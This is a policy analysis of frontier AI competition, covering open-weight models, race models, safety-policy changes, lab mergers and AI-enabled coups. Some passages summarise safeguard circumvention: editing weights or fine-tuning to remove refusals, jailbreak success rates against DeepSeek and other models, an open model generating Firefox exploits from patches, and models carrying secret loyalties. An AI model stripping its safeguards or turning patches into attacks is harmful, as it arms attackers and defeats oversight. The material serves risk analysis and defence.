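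The refusals of all 13 models, which came from several developers and had up to 72 billion parameters, depended on one simple feature that was easy to remove. This finding is useful to anyone trying to build safeguards that are harder to break. The closed models of 2026 are far larger and were trained differently, so the finding doesn't show that they are equally fragile.

The leaders employ people who run such experiments on the company's own models. Outsiders can study the internals of those models only if the company agrees, and the company may control what they publish. For example, Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's report on its research. Open-weight models let people with no connection to the developer check a claim.

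Scientists now use open-weight models a great deal. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million scientific articles for signs that the research had used a language model, rather than just mentioning one or using it to polish the text. Among papers from the first half of 2026 that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight family. Among those that used several, 87% used at least one open-weight family. In total, about 32,000 of 45,000 papers used open-weight models.

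Many of these papers didn't require access to the weights. Researchers may have chosen an open model because it was cheap or good at Chinese. Dunivin found that researchers at Chinese institutions had 2.23 times the odds of using one, and that the recent growth came mainly from Chinese models, especially Alibaba's Qwen.

If Alibaba stopped publishing weights, researchers could switch to Google's Gemma or OpenAI's gpt-oss, though few currently do. Of papers that used a single model family, 22% used Qwen, 1.9% used Gemma and 0.7% used gpt-oss. The substitutes might serve nearly as well for basic questions about how language models work. But for outsiders studying the most capable models, the closest available substitute is the open-weight model nearest the frontier, which has recently been a Chinese one.

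### Something to fall back on

A closed supplier can cut off its customers at any time. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding-tool company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. A year later, an order from the American government led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 for everybody. After Fable came back, nine in ten of the teams using it through Vercel in July were new to it. The earlier users had evidently switched to something else, though it may have been another Claude model rather than an open one.

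Customers who have downloaded an open-weight model can't lose it in this way. They also avoid relying on a supplier that might become a competitor, which Kulp reports is one of the attractions for the software company SmartBear. A hospital or a foreign ministry can run the model on its own machines, so its data never reaches the developer. Chinese law can require a Chinese company to hand over data from its own service, but the company has no data from copies run on other people's computers.

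Independence from the leader benefits even customers who never leave. A government that knows it could switch to a model four months behind the frontier has less to fear from a threat to cut off its access. The leader is least able to replace this contribution, because it can't protect customers against itself while it keeps its weights closed. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss offers some protection, but it was well behind OpenAI's best model when it came out.

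The protection is far from complete, because a customer also needs chips, electricity and engineers. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even if each takes only half a byte, the weights alone would fill the memory of 18 Nvidia H100 chips, and the user's text needs memory too. Taboga notes that even Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions within days of the launch because it couldn't serve everyone. A country without data centres would have to rent them abroad, and could lose access to those too.

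Some models are small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that such models matched frontier performance from no more than a year earlier. A country that lost access to all other models could therefore still have had roughly last year's AI, but it would need a source of new models because its old ones would soon be out of date. Some banks and hospitals prefer a closed supplier because they would have no company to sue if a downloaded model gave bad advice.

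### Misuse of models that nobody can recall

Because the developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw it or ban its users, people who misuse it face only the safeguards built into the model. Those safeguards can be weak. Arditi and colleagues could permanently suppress a model's refusals by editing its weights, without retraining it. Users can also train the refusals away with a modest number of examples.

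Some developers put little effort into safeguards. In September 2025 CAISI tested DeepSeek's models with a common technique for getting round refusals. The most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. That result is more than a year old, and closed models aren't secure either. AISI reported in December 2025 that its testers had found ways round the safeguards of every system they examined. But some of these took hours of expert work to find, and the developer of a closed model can block a method once it learns of it.

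The official institutes' clearest recent evidence about what open-weight models can do is on hacking. AISI and CAISI both found that the best open-weight models were less capable at it than the best closed models, but their tests don't show how often criminals use the models.

An experiment by Epoch AI in October suggests what such a model could do for an attacker. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. An attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw, then attack people who don't have the update yet. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. It only had to be good enough to finish before the update arrived, not the best model in the world. Defenders can use the same model to find out which fixes are most urgent, but they still have to get updates to everybody.

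A developer can be irrelevant to who builds AGI first and still be very important for misuse. A company six months behind may have almost no chance of winning the race, but misuse depends on when a dangerous ability first becomes available to people nobody is checking.

Suppose that in January the leader builds the first model that can break into most banks, and lets only the banks and a few security companies use it. In July an open-weight developer publishes one that is just as good. The banks have had six months to repair their software. Anyone can now attack whatever they haven't repaired, however careful the leader has been, so the open-weight developer determines when criminals get the ability.

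The least careful developer able to build a model that could help criminals sets the level of risk for everyone. If ten companies can build one and nine keep theirs behind strong safeguards, criminals will use the tenth company's. A laboratory's caution may then achieve little except to give defenders time before the tenth company catches up.

The same reasoning limits how much blame one open-weight developer deserves. If one company published a model in July and a second would have published a similar one in August, the first could have delayed the danger by only one month by holding back. If five companies would have published such models, one each month from July to November, all five would have to hold back to keep the technology from criminals beyond November. A developer well ahead of the other open-weight developers is more to blame, because its release could bring the danger forward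 by many months.

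## Do rivals make the leader faster and less careful?

In theory, a rival close behind should make the leader cut corners, and a distant one should have much less effect. The evidence from real companies is more limited.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

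A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e, or "enmity", is how much the teams mind losing to each other. When e is 0, they don't care who wins, so they take every precaution, and when e is 1, they think losing is as bad as a disaster.

Each team's capability is random and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. If µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If µ is 10, capability matters ten times as much. The table shows the probability of a disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

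| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 10 | 5 teams, µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, but they can make it less likely when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. A strong team then expects to win and takes few risks, so a disaster is likely only if every team is weak, which is less common with five teams than with two. If teams know one another's capabilities, even a strong leader takes risks when a rival is close behind, and a close rival is more likely with five teams.

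When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The runner-up never wins in this version, but it strongly affects whether the winner's AI is safe. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a 70% chance of causing a disaster, and one that is 0.1 ahead has a 90% chance. The team in third place has no effect unless the runner-up drops out.

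Real companies fall between the last two rows, since they can test each other's public models but not the unreleased ones. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every precaution reduces speed. But a company whose customers pay more for a reliable model would have a commercial reason to do some safety work, however close its rivals were.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies similar reasoning to two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or go faster by moving resources away from reducing risk. If both think the benefit of arriving first outweighs the extra risk, both are likely to go faster, and they can get stuck racing even though they would be better off if both slowed down. If they think the risk outweighs the benefit, they may still race, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable.

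### When the follower gives up

A small lead has the opposite effect in some models of patent races. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) describes two firms that each need a fixed number of steps to make an invention. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Each firm learns what its rival did one period late.

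Two firms that are level near the end of the race both go at full speed. But a firm two or more steps behind gives up at once, because the leader can always respond before the follower catches up. The leader then slows to the cheaper pace. As the delay in seeing a rival's progress shrinks to zero, even the smallest lead becomes enough to make the follower give up. Followers are more willing to continue if they can leapfrog the leader. In another version of the model, research has two stages, and a follower may stay in the race because it could get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader does.

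OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have repeatedly overtaken one another, so on this theory they should race hard. Second-tier laboratories should mostly have given up, but they haven't. One reason may be that in the patent models the loser gets nothing, whereas an AI company can make money from the second-best or tenth-best model. xAI's decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic looks a little like a follower giving up part of the race.

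A bigger prize also makes a leader less willing to slow down. Suppose a patent is worth 22 and taking two steps in one period costs 2. By Fudenberg and colleagues' formula, a leader that is one step ahead with three steps left chooses the slower pace 22% of the time. If the patent is worth 42, that falls to 11%. The prize for AGI could be enormous, so the leader might keep hurrying until its lead was completely secure. Even if it slowed down, it might not use the time for safety. The leader in the patent models slows down to save money, and the models don't include safety.

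Challengers may have more to gain from a better product than the leader does. In an invented example, the leader earns $60 billion a year, and a better model would earn its owner $70 billion a year. Releasing that model would gain the leader only $10 billion a year, but it would gain a challenger with no earnings $70 billion. Economists have used this reasoning to explain why trailing firms might innovate more than leaders, for instance in the disk drive industry.

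But the leader can relax only if it expects the challenger to fail. If one or the other is sure to release the better model and take the whole market, the difference between winning and losing is $70 billion for each. A credible challenger therefore gives the leader as much reason to hurry as the challenger has.

### What an extra laboratory does

Gan's model of three laboratories measures the trade-off between safety and speed in months. Takeoff lasts 18 months when they race. A slower takeoff gives safety researchers more time to learn how to prevent a catastrophe, which in this model means losing control of AI. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger, measured by adding up the monthly risks of catastrophe:

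danger a month must remove = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, and r is the rate at which they discount later profits, 0.25% a month. κ is how much arriving a month earlier improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, 7.5%. π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, one half. With three laboratories, a month of delay has to remove 8.3%.

Both terms rise with the number of laboratories. A laboratory that accounts for a third of the danger can remove only a third as much by slowing down as the whole industry could. A month's delay must therefore remove three times as large a share of the laboratory's own danger to be worthwhile. Each additional rival could also win the prize while the laboratory waits. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, none could lose the prize by waiting. A month's delay would then have to remove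 only 0.25% of the danger to be worthwhile, and takeoff would last 69 months.

A fourth laboratory raises the threshold to 10.6%. All four then spend 95% of their compute on capability research, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75% to 81%. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead of sharing a fixed total, the others may slow down when it arrives, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

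#### Complete openness

Gan finds that complete openness would slow the laboratories as much as the common rule would. If they all published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead of the others, and each would take account of all the danger its research added.

Today's open-weight developers fall far short of complete openness, because they don't publish everything they learned while making their models. Gan acknowledges that any delay in publishing gives the publisher a head start, and that foreign rivals could use the findings too. Gan's model also leaves out misuse, which complete openness could make much worse.

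#### What the numbers can support

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share. The model therefore can't be evidence that competition makes laboratories race that hard. It does show that if the danger is that high and laboratories still race that hard, impatience and shared responsibility for the danger aren't enough to explain why.

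The result is weaker if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowers the risk at full speed from 75% to 25%, competition for the prize accounts for 44% of the extra risk from racing on average, down from 65%. If takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads the laboratories to spend half their compute on capability research. The model is therefore least reliable for fast takeoffs, where a small lead would matter most.

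### People playing an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests some of these ideas on people. The researchers analysed the choices of 338 people, whom they recruited online and paired up as rival companies. In each round, both players chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points in each round:

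| Player's choice | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Games lasted nine rounds on average, and players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever had gone further won 100 points, and tied players split them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

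People still often chose unsafe when the maximum risk of losing their points was 90%, though racing then made little sense. Someone who chose unsafe in all nine rounds against a rival who always chose safe would win about 122 points but keep them only one time in ten, for an average of 12. Two players who always chose safe would get 59 each.

The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked risk would play less safely. Neither prediction was right, so they looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level and had just chosen safe, the odds were about 1.8 times as high.

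If both players had just chosen safe, each step a player was ahead cut the odds of choosing unsafe by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them. The effect of falling behind is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. It also seems to disappear among players who had just chosen unsafe.

The rival's last move is a more reliable predictor, and it can also make people more careful, since players whose rivals chose safe were more likely to switch to safe. But every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved alone. The risks a player took also endangered only that player, whereas a catastrophe at one AI company could harm everyone.

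### A lead as time for safety

If a leader stops improving its model, it can work on testing and safeguards until its rivals catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why catching up can take much longer than the calendar lag, using the example of one country that is six months behind another.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower's own research continues, but it has less and less left to learn. Suppose its own research closes a fixed amount of the capability gap each month, a, and learning closes a fraction δ of whatever gap remains. If the gap is G when the leader stops, then

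catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

If the follower had been keeping pace until the leader stopped, the catch-up time is (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u times the calendar lag, where u is the follower's progress from learning from the leader divided by its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower learns very little from the leader, the catch-up time almost equals the calendar lag. If it learns four times as much as it discovers, the catch-up time is about twice the lag, so a leader six months ahead has about 12 months before the follower catches up.

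Gan chose the six-month and 12-month figures to match estimates from the AI Futures Project, and calculates from them that the follower would get 81% of its initial progress from the leader. The calculation shows how both estimates could be right, but it isn't independent evidence for either.

In the same example, if the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the probability of a catastrophe in either country falls from 80% to 29%. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country completes its takeoff. By the end of the pause, the follower has caught up. If the leader slows down instead of pausing, it can stay ahead only by advancing at least as fast as the follower's own research.

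Catch-up time also shrinks as the follower acquires more chips. If both countries agree to pause, a follower that cheats immediately would need 12 months to catch up. That falls to under nine months if it starts cheating after a year and under six if it starts after two years, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much compute, would need only 4.4 months from the beginning. OpenAI and Anthropic both have plenty of compute and do their own research, so they are more like this pair than like a leader and an imitator. A lead of a few weeks over such a rival leaves very little time for safety work. An open-weight developer that depends heavily on distillation might give the leader more time than its calendar lag suggests.

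### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic has openly made its caution depend on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for limiting catastrophic risk. Earlier versions committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up (PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, dropped that commitment and made a pause depend on how far ahead Anthropic is. Anthropic kept the policy's appendix of commitments related to competitors in July's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

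*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, summarises the company's reasons. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger an expensive pause.

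Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to them. A commenter on the post objected that replacing an unconditional promise with a conditional one was still a massive change.

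Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence by itself, because competitors are a convenient excuse for dropping a burdensome promise. But the new policy resembles the leader's behaviour in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where precautions depend on the size of the lead. In November OpenAI matched Anthropic's best public model within weeks, so Anthropic could hardly have paused for long without losing its lead, unless its unreleased models were much further ahead.

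Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also discussed the problem in 2026. Gan cites him on the objection that a laboratory may lose its commercial lead to a rival if it slows its capability research.

Companies may also release finished models sooner when rivals are close. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that OpenAI waited about twice as long to release GPT-4 as Anthropic waited to release Claude Fable 5. GPT-4 then led for almost a year, while Anthropic's rivals were much closer when it released Fable 5. This fits the theory, but two models are far too few to establish a trend, and outsiders don't know how much of either delay was for safety testing.

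The same company can encourage both speed and caution. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI, while Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, warned that society might not be ready for AGI.

#### Whether rivals can make each other more careful

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. When rivals accept the same obligations, each is less likely to lose business to the others by meeting them. But the US president signed the accord too, so the companies may have signed more because of political pressure than because of competition.

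The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. In Gan's model, if the accord led every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%, the laboratories would respond to the lower danger by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would then fall from 75% to 54%. With safety research at 25% and a common rule on speed, it would fall to 4%.

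By Amar Ujala's count, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released models about two and a half times as often in the weeks after the accord, between 7 October and 18 November, as they had earlier in the year. Some were small, and the companies had probably started preparing many of them before the accord, so the count doesn't show that anyone skipped a safety test.

Fear of a rival can also weaken the rules a leader must follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The Trump administration nevertheless talks of removing "unnecessary regulatory barriers" so that the United States can win. If it relaxes safety rules for that reason, Chinese developers will have made American companies less careful without overtaking, or perhaps even trying to overtake, any of them.

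## Should competitors be supported, merged or discouraged?

Governments could merge the leading developers into one project, help trailing developers keep up, or make it harder for them to compete. If close rivals make the leader less careful, having fewer of them might be safer, but those rivals may also be the only organisations able to stop a leader that tries to seize power. People who mainly fear losing control of AI tend to want fewer developers, while those who mainly fear what its owners might do with it tend to want more.

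### One Western project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares several competing developers with a single project closely tied to the US government. The comparison covers racing, security and the concentration of power.

#### Racing

A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it would have less reason to skip safety tests. Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project might still compete with each other, and regulation could slow companies down without a merger. A merger would also end some useful competition. Rival companies look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell which products are safer.

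A merger could make the race with China either more or less intense. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together used 2.6 times as much compute as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025. A merged project with all that compute might get further ahead of China, and could then slow down when its systems became dangerous without losing its lead. But China might merge its own developers in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. And if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to order a pause.

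The merged project might also be badly run. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and when to give up on an idea, and a badly managed organisation could achieve less than a good one with a tenth of its budget. At present a well-managed company can overtake a badly managed one, but a merger would leave no Western competitor to do so. A slow project would put the West at a disadvantage against China, though it might give safety researchers more time.

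#### Security

A single project would give spies fewer security systems to attack, and the government could protect it with its best defences. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their model weights.

Hadshar and Davidson reply that the government could give the same help to several companies, or make them meet a high standard at their own expense. A single project would also attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, it would have more staff and buildings to protect. They therefore expect a merger to be better at stopping weaker thieves than at stopping China, which would try harder. They acknowledge that they aren't security experts and could be wrong about merging if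 the government can protect one project but not several.

#### Concentration of power

Without competitors, the project could keep its best models for itself and lose no customers. No other Western developer would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct. The government would also be more involved in one project than in each of several because, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, there is only one president to deal with them all.

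Rules could limit the project's power, for instance by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by forbidding it to lobby politicians and invest in the media. But Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop the project from ignoring these rules once it was powerful enough. Customers can't leave a monopoly for a rival when it treats them badly, so it obeys its rules only as long as somebody can enforce them.

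#### Their tentative conclusion

Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They are very uncertain about this, but they also think nobody should be very confident that merging would be good.

Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the probability of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. If, as in Gan's model, a common limit on speed cut that risk from 75% to 6%, ending the race would be worth a considerable risk of dictatorship. But a government could in principle impose that limit on separate companies, so a merger is necessary only if the government can't enforce it.

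Some people favour merging early because they think a merger will happen anyway, and doing it early would leave more time to design the project well. Hadshar and Davidson don't think a merger is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, the market can support a second project.

They also think a project's design matters more than whether there is one project or several. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on merging but describes what a safer government project would need, including a board with the legal power to block new training runs and a way for technical staff to trigger an emergency pause. It would also need to get urgent warnings to its leaders quickly. One precedent is CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence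 took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A fast warning would help only if the person who received it wanted to stop, so faster warnings wouldn't resolve Hadshar and Davidson's worry about who controls the project.

#### Sharing the project between countries

Several countries could own the project jointly, which would make it harder for one president or one company to control it. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a design based on Intelsat, an international organisation for communications satellites. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founding members. The United States could block a major decision but couldn't make one alone. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every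 founding member would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres.

The proposal tentatively favours such a project over private development, but its author has since become more hesitant, partly because software progress may speed up further software progress less than the author first thought, and partly because companies may solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Both possibilities reduce the value of giving one project a monopoly during the most dangerous months.

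### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

A company could also give up the race voluntarily. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

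The meaning of "success" is unclear in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and two equally good rivals are each likely to build AGI within two years. All three meet the condition if success means building AGI, but none does if it means building AGI first, because each has only a one-in-three chance of that. So the promise works best when one rival is clearly ahead, which has rarely been the case. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough. And because it announced the beginning of the "AGI era" in September 2026, it could argue that nobody else can now build AGI first.

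OpenAI appears never to have acted on the promise. It came closest to a merger in November 2023, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and approached Dario Amodei of Anthropic about replacing him and combining the companies. Amodei declined both offers, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger*. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reports that OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever later testified that Anthropic had at first expressed "excitement". The Marketing AI Institute reports that Sutskever said the talks collapsed because of "practical obstacles", and that former board member Helen Toner disputed his account of her part in them.

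The proposed merger didn't test the Charter, because OpenAI wasn't stepping aside for a rival that had overtaken it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was then the leading model, and The Information described the merger as part of the board's effort to recruit Amodei. But the episode suggests that a merger would be hard to arrange at short notice, even if one company's board wanted it.

The promise may no longer be in force. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) leaves it out and says instead that OpenAI expects to need periods of collaboration with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer step aside. But Altman's document doesn't withdraw the Charter, and OpenAI could collaborate temporarily on safety whether or not the promise still holds. OpenAI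 had already described the promise more loosely in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, as helping other organisations to "advance safety" instead of racing them.

If OpenAI did keep the promise, the effect could be large. Its chips would have given Anthropic about two and a half times as much compute at the end of 2025. But the combined project would have one fewer competitor to restrain it, so Hadshar and Davidson's objection to a government merger would partly apply to a voluntary merger too.

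### Rivals as a check on the leader

Davidson also co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, he considers why companies that make fighter planes don't use them to overthrow governments. One reason is that they need soldiers to operate the weapons, and soldiers are loyal to the law. Another is that armies buy from several companies, which would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers. If a single AGI project also built all of an army's AI systems, it wouldn't need to collude with other companies.

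However, having several suppliers may not be enough. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with control of only 10% of the AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. If three companies each supplied a third of an army's systems, one disloyal company would control more than three times that share. The government would therefore have to decide in advance what the other two companies' systems should do if the first company's turned against it.

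Rivals could also help prevent a coup long before it started. Their experts could examine the leader's models for secret loyalties, meaning hidden instructions to serve a particular person. They could give the government a second supplier by selling it a model nearly as good as the leader's. They could find and fix flaws in military software before the leader exploited them. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* argues that Anthropic's Mythos, which can find and exploit such flaws by itself, makes it more plausible that someone could hack an autonomous army.

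How close a rival must be to the leader depends on what the rival is trying to do. Finding a secret loyalty in the leader's model takes expertise and access to that model, so a company a year behind might manage it. Defending against hacking takes a model nearly as good as the attacker's. Suppose the leader builds a model that can break into most military systems, and needs 13 weeks to prepare a coup. A rival three weeks behind would have a similar model for the last ten of those weeks. Open-weight models would not catch up in time, because the best of them are at least four months behind at hacking.

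This argument depends on rivals opposing a coup instead of joining it or attempting their own. With more developers, more people could try to seize power, but each would have less of an advantage over everybody else. The argument also depends on the rivals remaining independent. Three laboratories that run on the same company's chips may not be much of a check on that company.

Altman would instead counter concentrated power by giving as many people as possible access to AGI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that he doesn't propose competing suppliers as the alternative to control by a few companies, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier. Access protects people less if it all comes from one company, because that company can withdraw it or keep a better model for itself.

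### What governments can offer trailing developers

The simplest way to support rivals is to buy from them. A defence ministry that splits its contracts between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google doesn't have to create a new competitor, but it does have to pay for maintaining more than one system.

Bringing a trailing laboratory to the frontier would cost far more than a government grant of $1 billion, which would pay for only a fiftieth of the compute OpenAI expects to buy in 2026. Such a grant could still support safety research, tests of other companies' models, and small models for languages that the leaders neglect. Governments could also pay for open-weight models, since developers seem to recover less than half the cost of openness in the short term. To reduce misuse, governments could make the money conditional on safety tests and a delay before release, which would give defenders time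 to repair their software.

Competition authorities could stop the leader from buying its closest rival or signing contracts that shut others out of the chip market. This costs little, but large cases often take years. Competition law could also hinder safety, because an agreement between rivals to slow development can look like a cartel.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest more direct limits on the leader's advantage. A government could require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It could also require the leader to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best. At the growth rates in the "meek models" calculation, a leader's effective compute rises about 14-fold a year, so a tenfold difference equals about ten months of progress. If AI research sped up tenfold, the same difference would equal about one month.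 The rule would therefore still limit the capability gap in a fast takeoff, when a lead is most dangerous. But every buyer would hold powerful weights, and a thief would need to break into only one buyer's systems to steal them.

### Making it harder for rivals to compete

If more developers mean more racing, as in Gan's model, a government could try to limit their number. Each additional developer also adds to the risk that something goes wrong. If each had a 5% chance a year of having its weights stolen, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 14% with three developers and 40% with ten. These numbers are invented, and they overstate the danger from small developers, whose models are less worth stealing, but not from a careless company close to the frontier.

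This strategy assumes that regulation can't make all the developers careful enough, and that those that remain would use their more secure position to slow down. The effect also depends on which measure the government chooses.

- A licence could be compulsory for large training runs. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval for any above 10²⁷ operations. That is about 15 times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for GPT-5 and 100 times its estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so it would restrict the leaders before most open-weight developers.
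- Limits on chips could stop a rival much earlier. The draft treaty makes the right to buy advanced chips a benefit of membership. In the United States, Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the Defense Production Act might let the president direct so many chips to one project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though people disagree about whether this would work in practice.
- Limits on open release would affect developers that publish their weights and leave closed ones alone. Davidson told AXRP that such limits might become necessary at some point or might never be, depending on how far ahead closed models are and how quickly people can use them to build defences.

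The main objection is that these measures protect whichever company is already ahead. A licence that costs $100 million to obtain would take 0.2% of what OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026, but it could take more than a new laboratory's entire budget. The leader also isn't necessarily the most careful developer. Suppose the leader has a 50% chance of reaching AGI first and its rivals share the other 50%. If the leader would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time after getting there first, and a rival 10% of the time, the total risk is 15%. Shutting out the rivals raises the risk to 20% if the leader is no more careful once it is alone, and reduces it only if the leader's own risk falls below 15%.

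A limit on how fast anyone may scale up avoids much of this problem, because the leader reaches that limit first. A rule that only keeps newcomers out leaves the leader free to scale up as fast as before.

### How the choice depends on timelines

Two cases show how much the choice between supporting, merging and discouraging competitors depends on timing. In the fast case, AGI arrives in mid-2027, about seven months after the end of November 2026, and takeoff lasts a few months. In the slow case, AGI arrives in the 2040s and takeoff lasts several years.

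#### A government

In the fast case, the US government has no time to create a competitor, since even xAI needed 28 months to reach the frontier. A treaty or a big competition case would probably take too long too. The government could still help the leading companies protect their weights, inspect their unreleased models and make sure the army doesn't depend on one supplier. If inspectors found that the companies were skipping tests to compete with each other, the government could impose a common limit on the speed of development. A merger would be a last resort, because moving thousands of staff and combining the companies' computer systems could use up much of the seven months.

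In the slow case, merging now could mean 15 years or more of monopoly before AGI arrived, with no rival to replace the merged project if it was badly run. Supporting rivals makes much more sense, because a competition case has time to finish and a laboratory that gets help today has time to catch up. The government could also test a licensing system on weaker models first.

A government without a leading AI company has a similar choice. In the fast case, its best hope of influence may be to bargain with something the leader needs, such as the Dutch machines for making chips. In the slow case, several countries could build a competitor together. Forethought gives the example of Airbus, which France, Germany, Spain and the UK set up partly to avoid an American monopoly in jet airliners. Airbus now has most of the market, but took decades to get there.

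#### A philanthropic funder

A foundation with $50 million can't make a trailing laboratory competitive in the fast case, because the money would cover only about nine hours of OpenAI's expected compute spending. It would do more good supporting work that the leaders could use immediately, such as tests for secret loyalties or better protection for model weights. Hadshar and Davidson recommend both kinds of work whether there is one AGI project or several. Davidson also thinks that, because so few people work on preventing coups, extra work there is worth more than extra work on preventing AI takeover.

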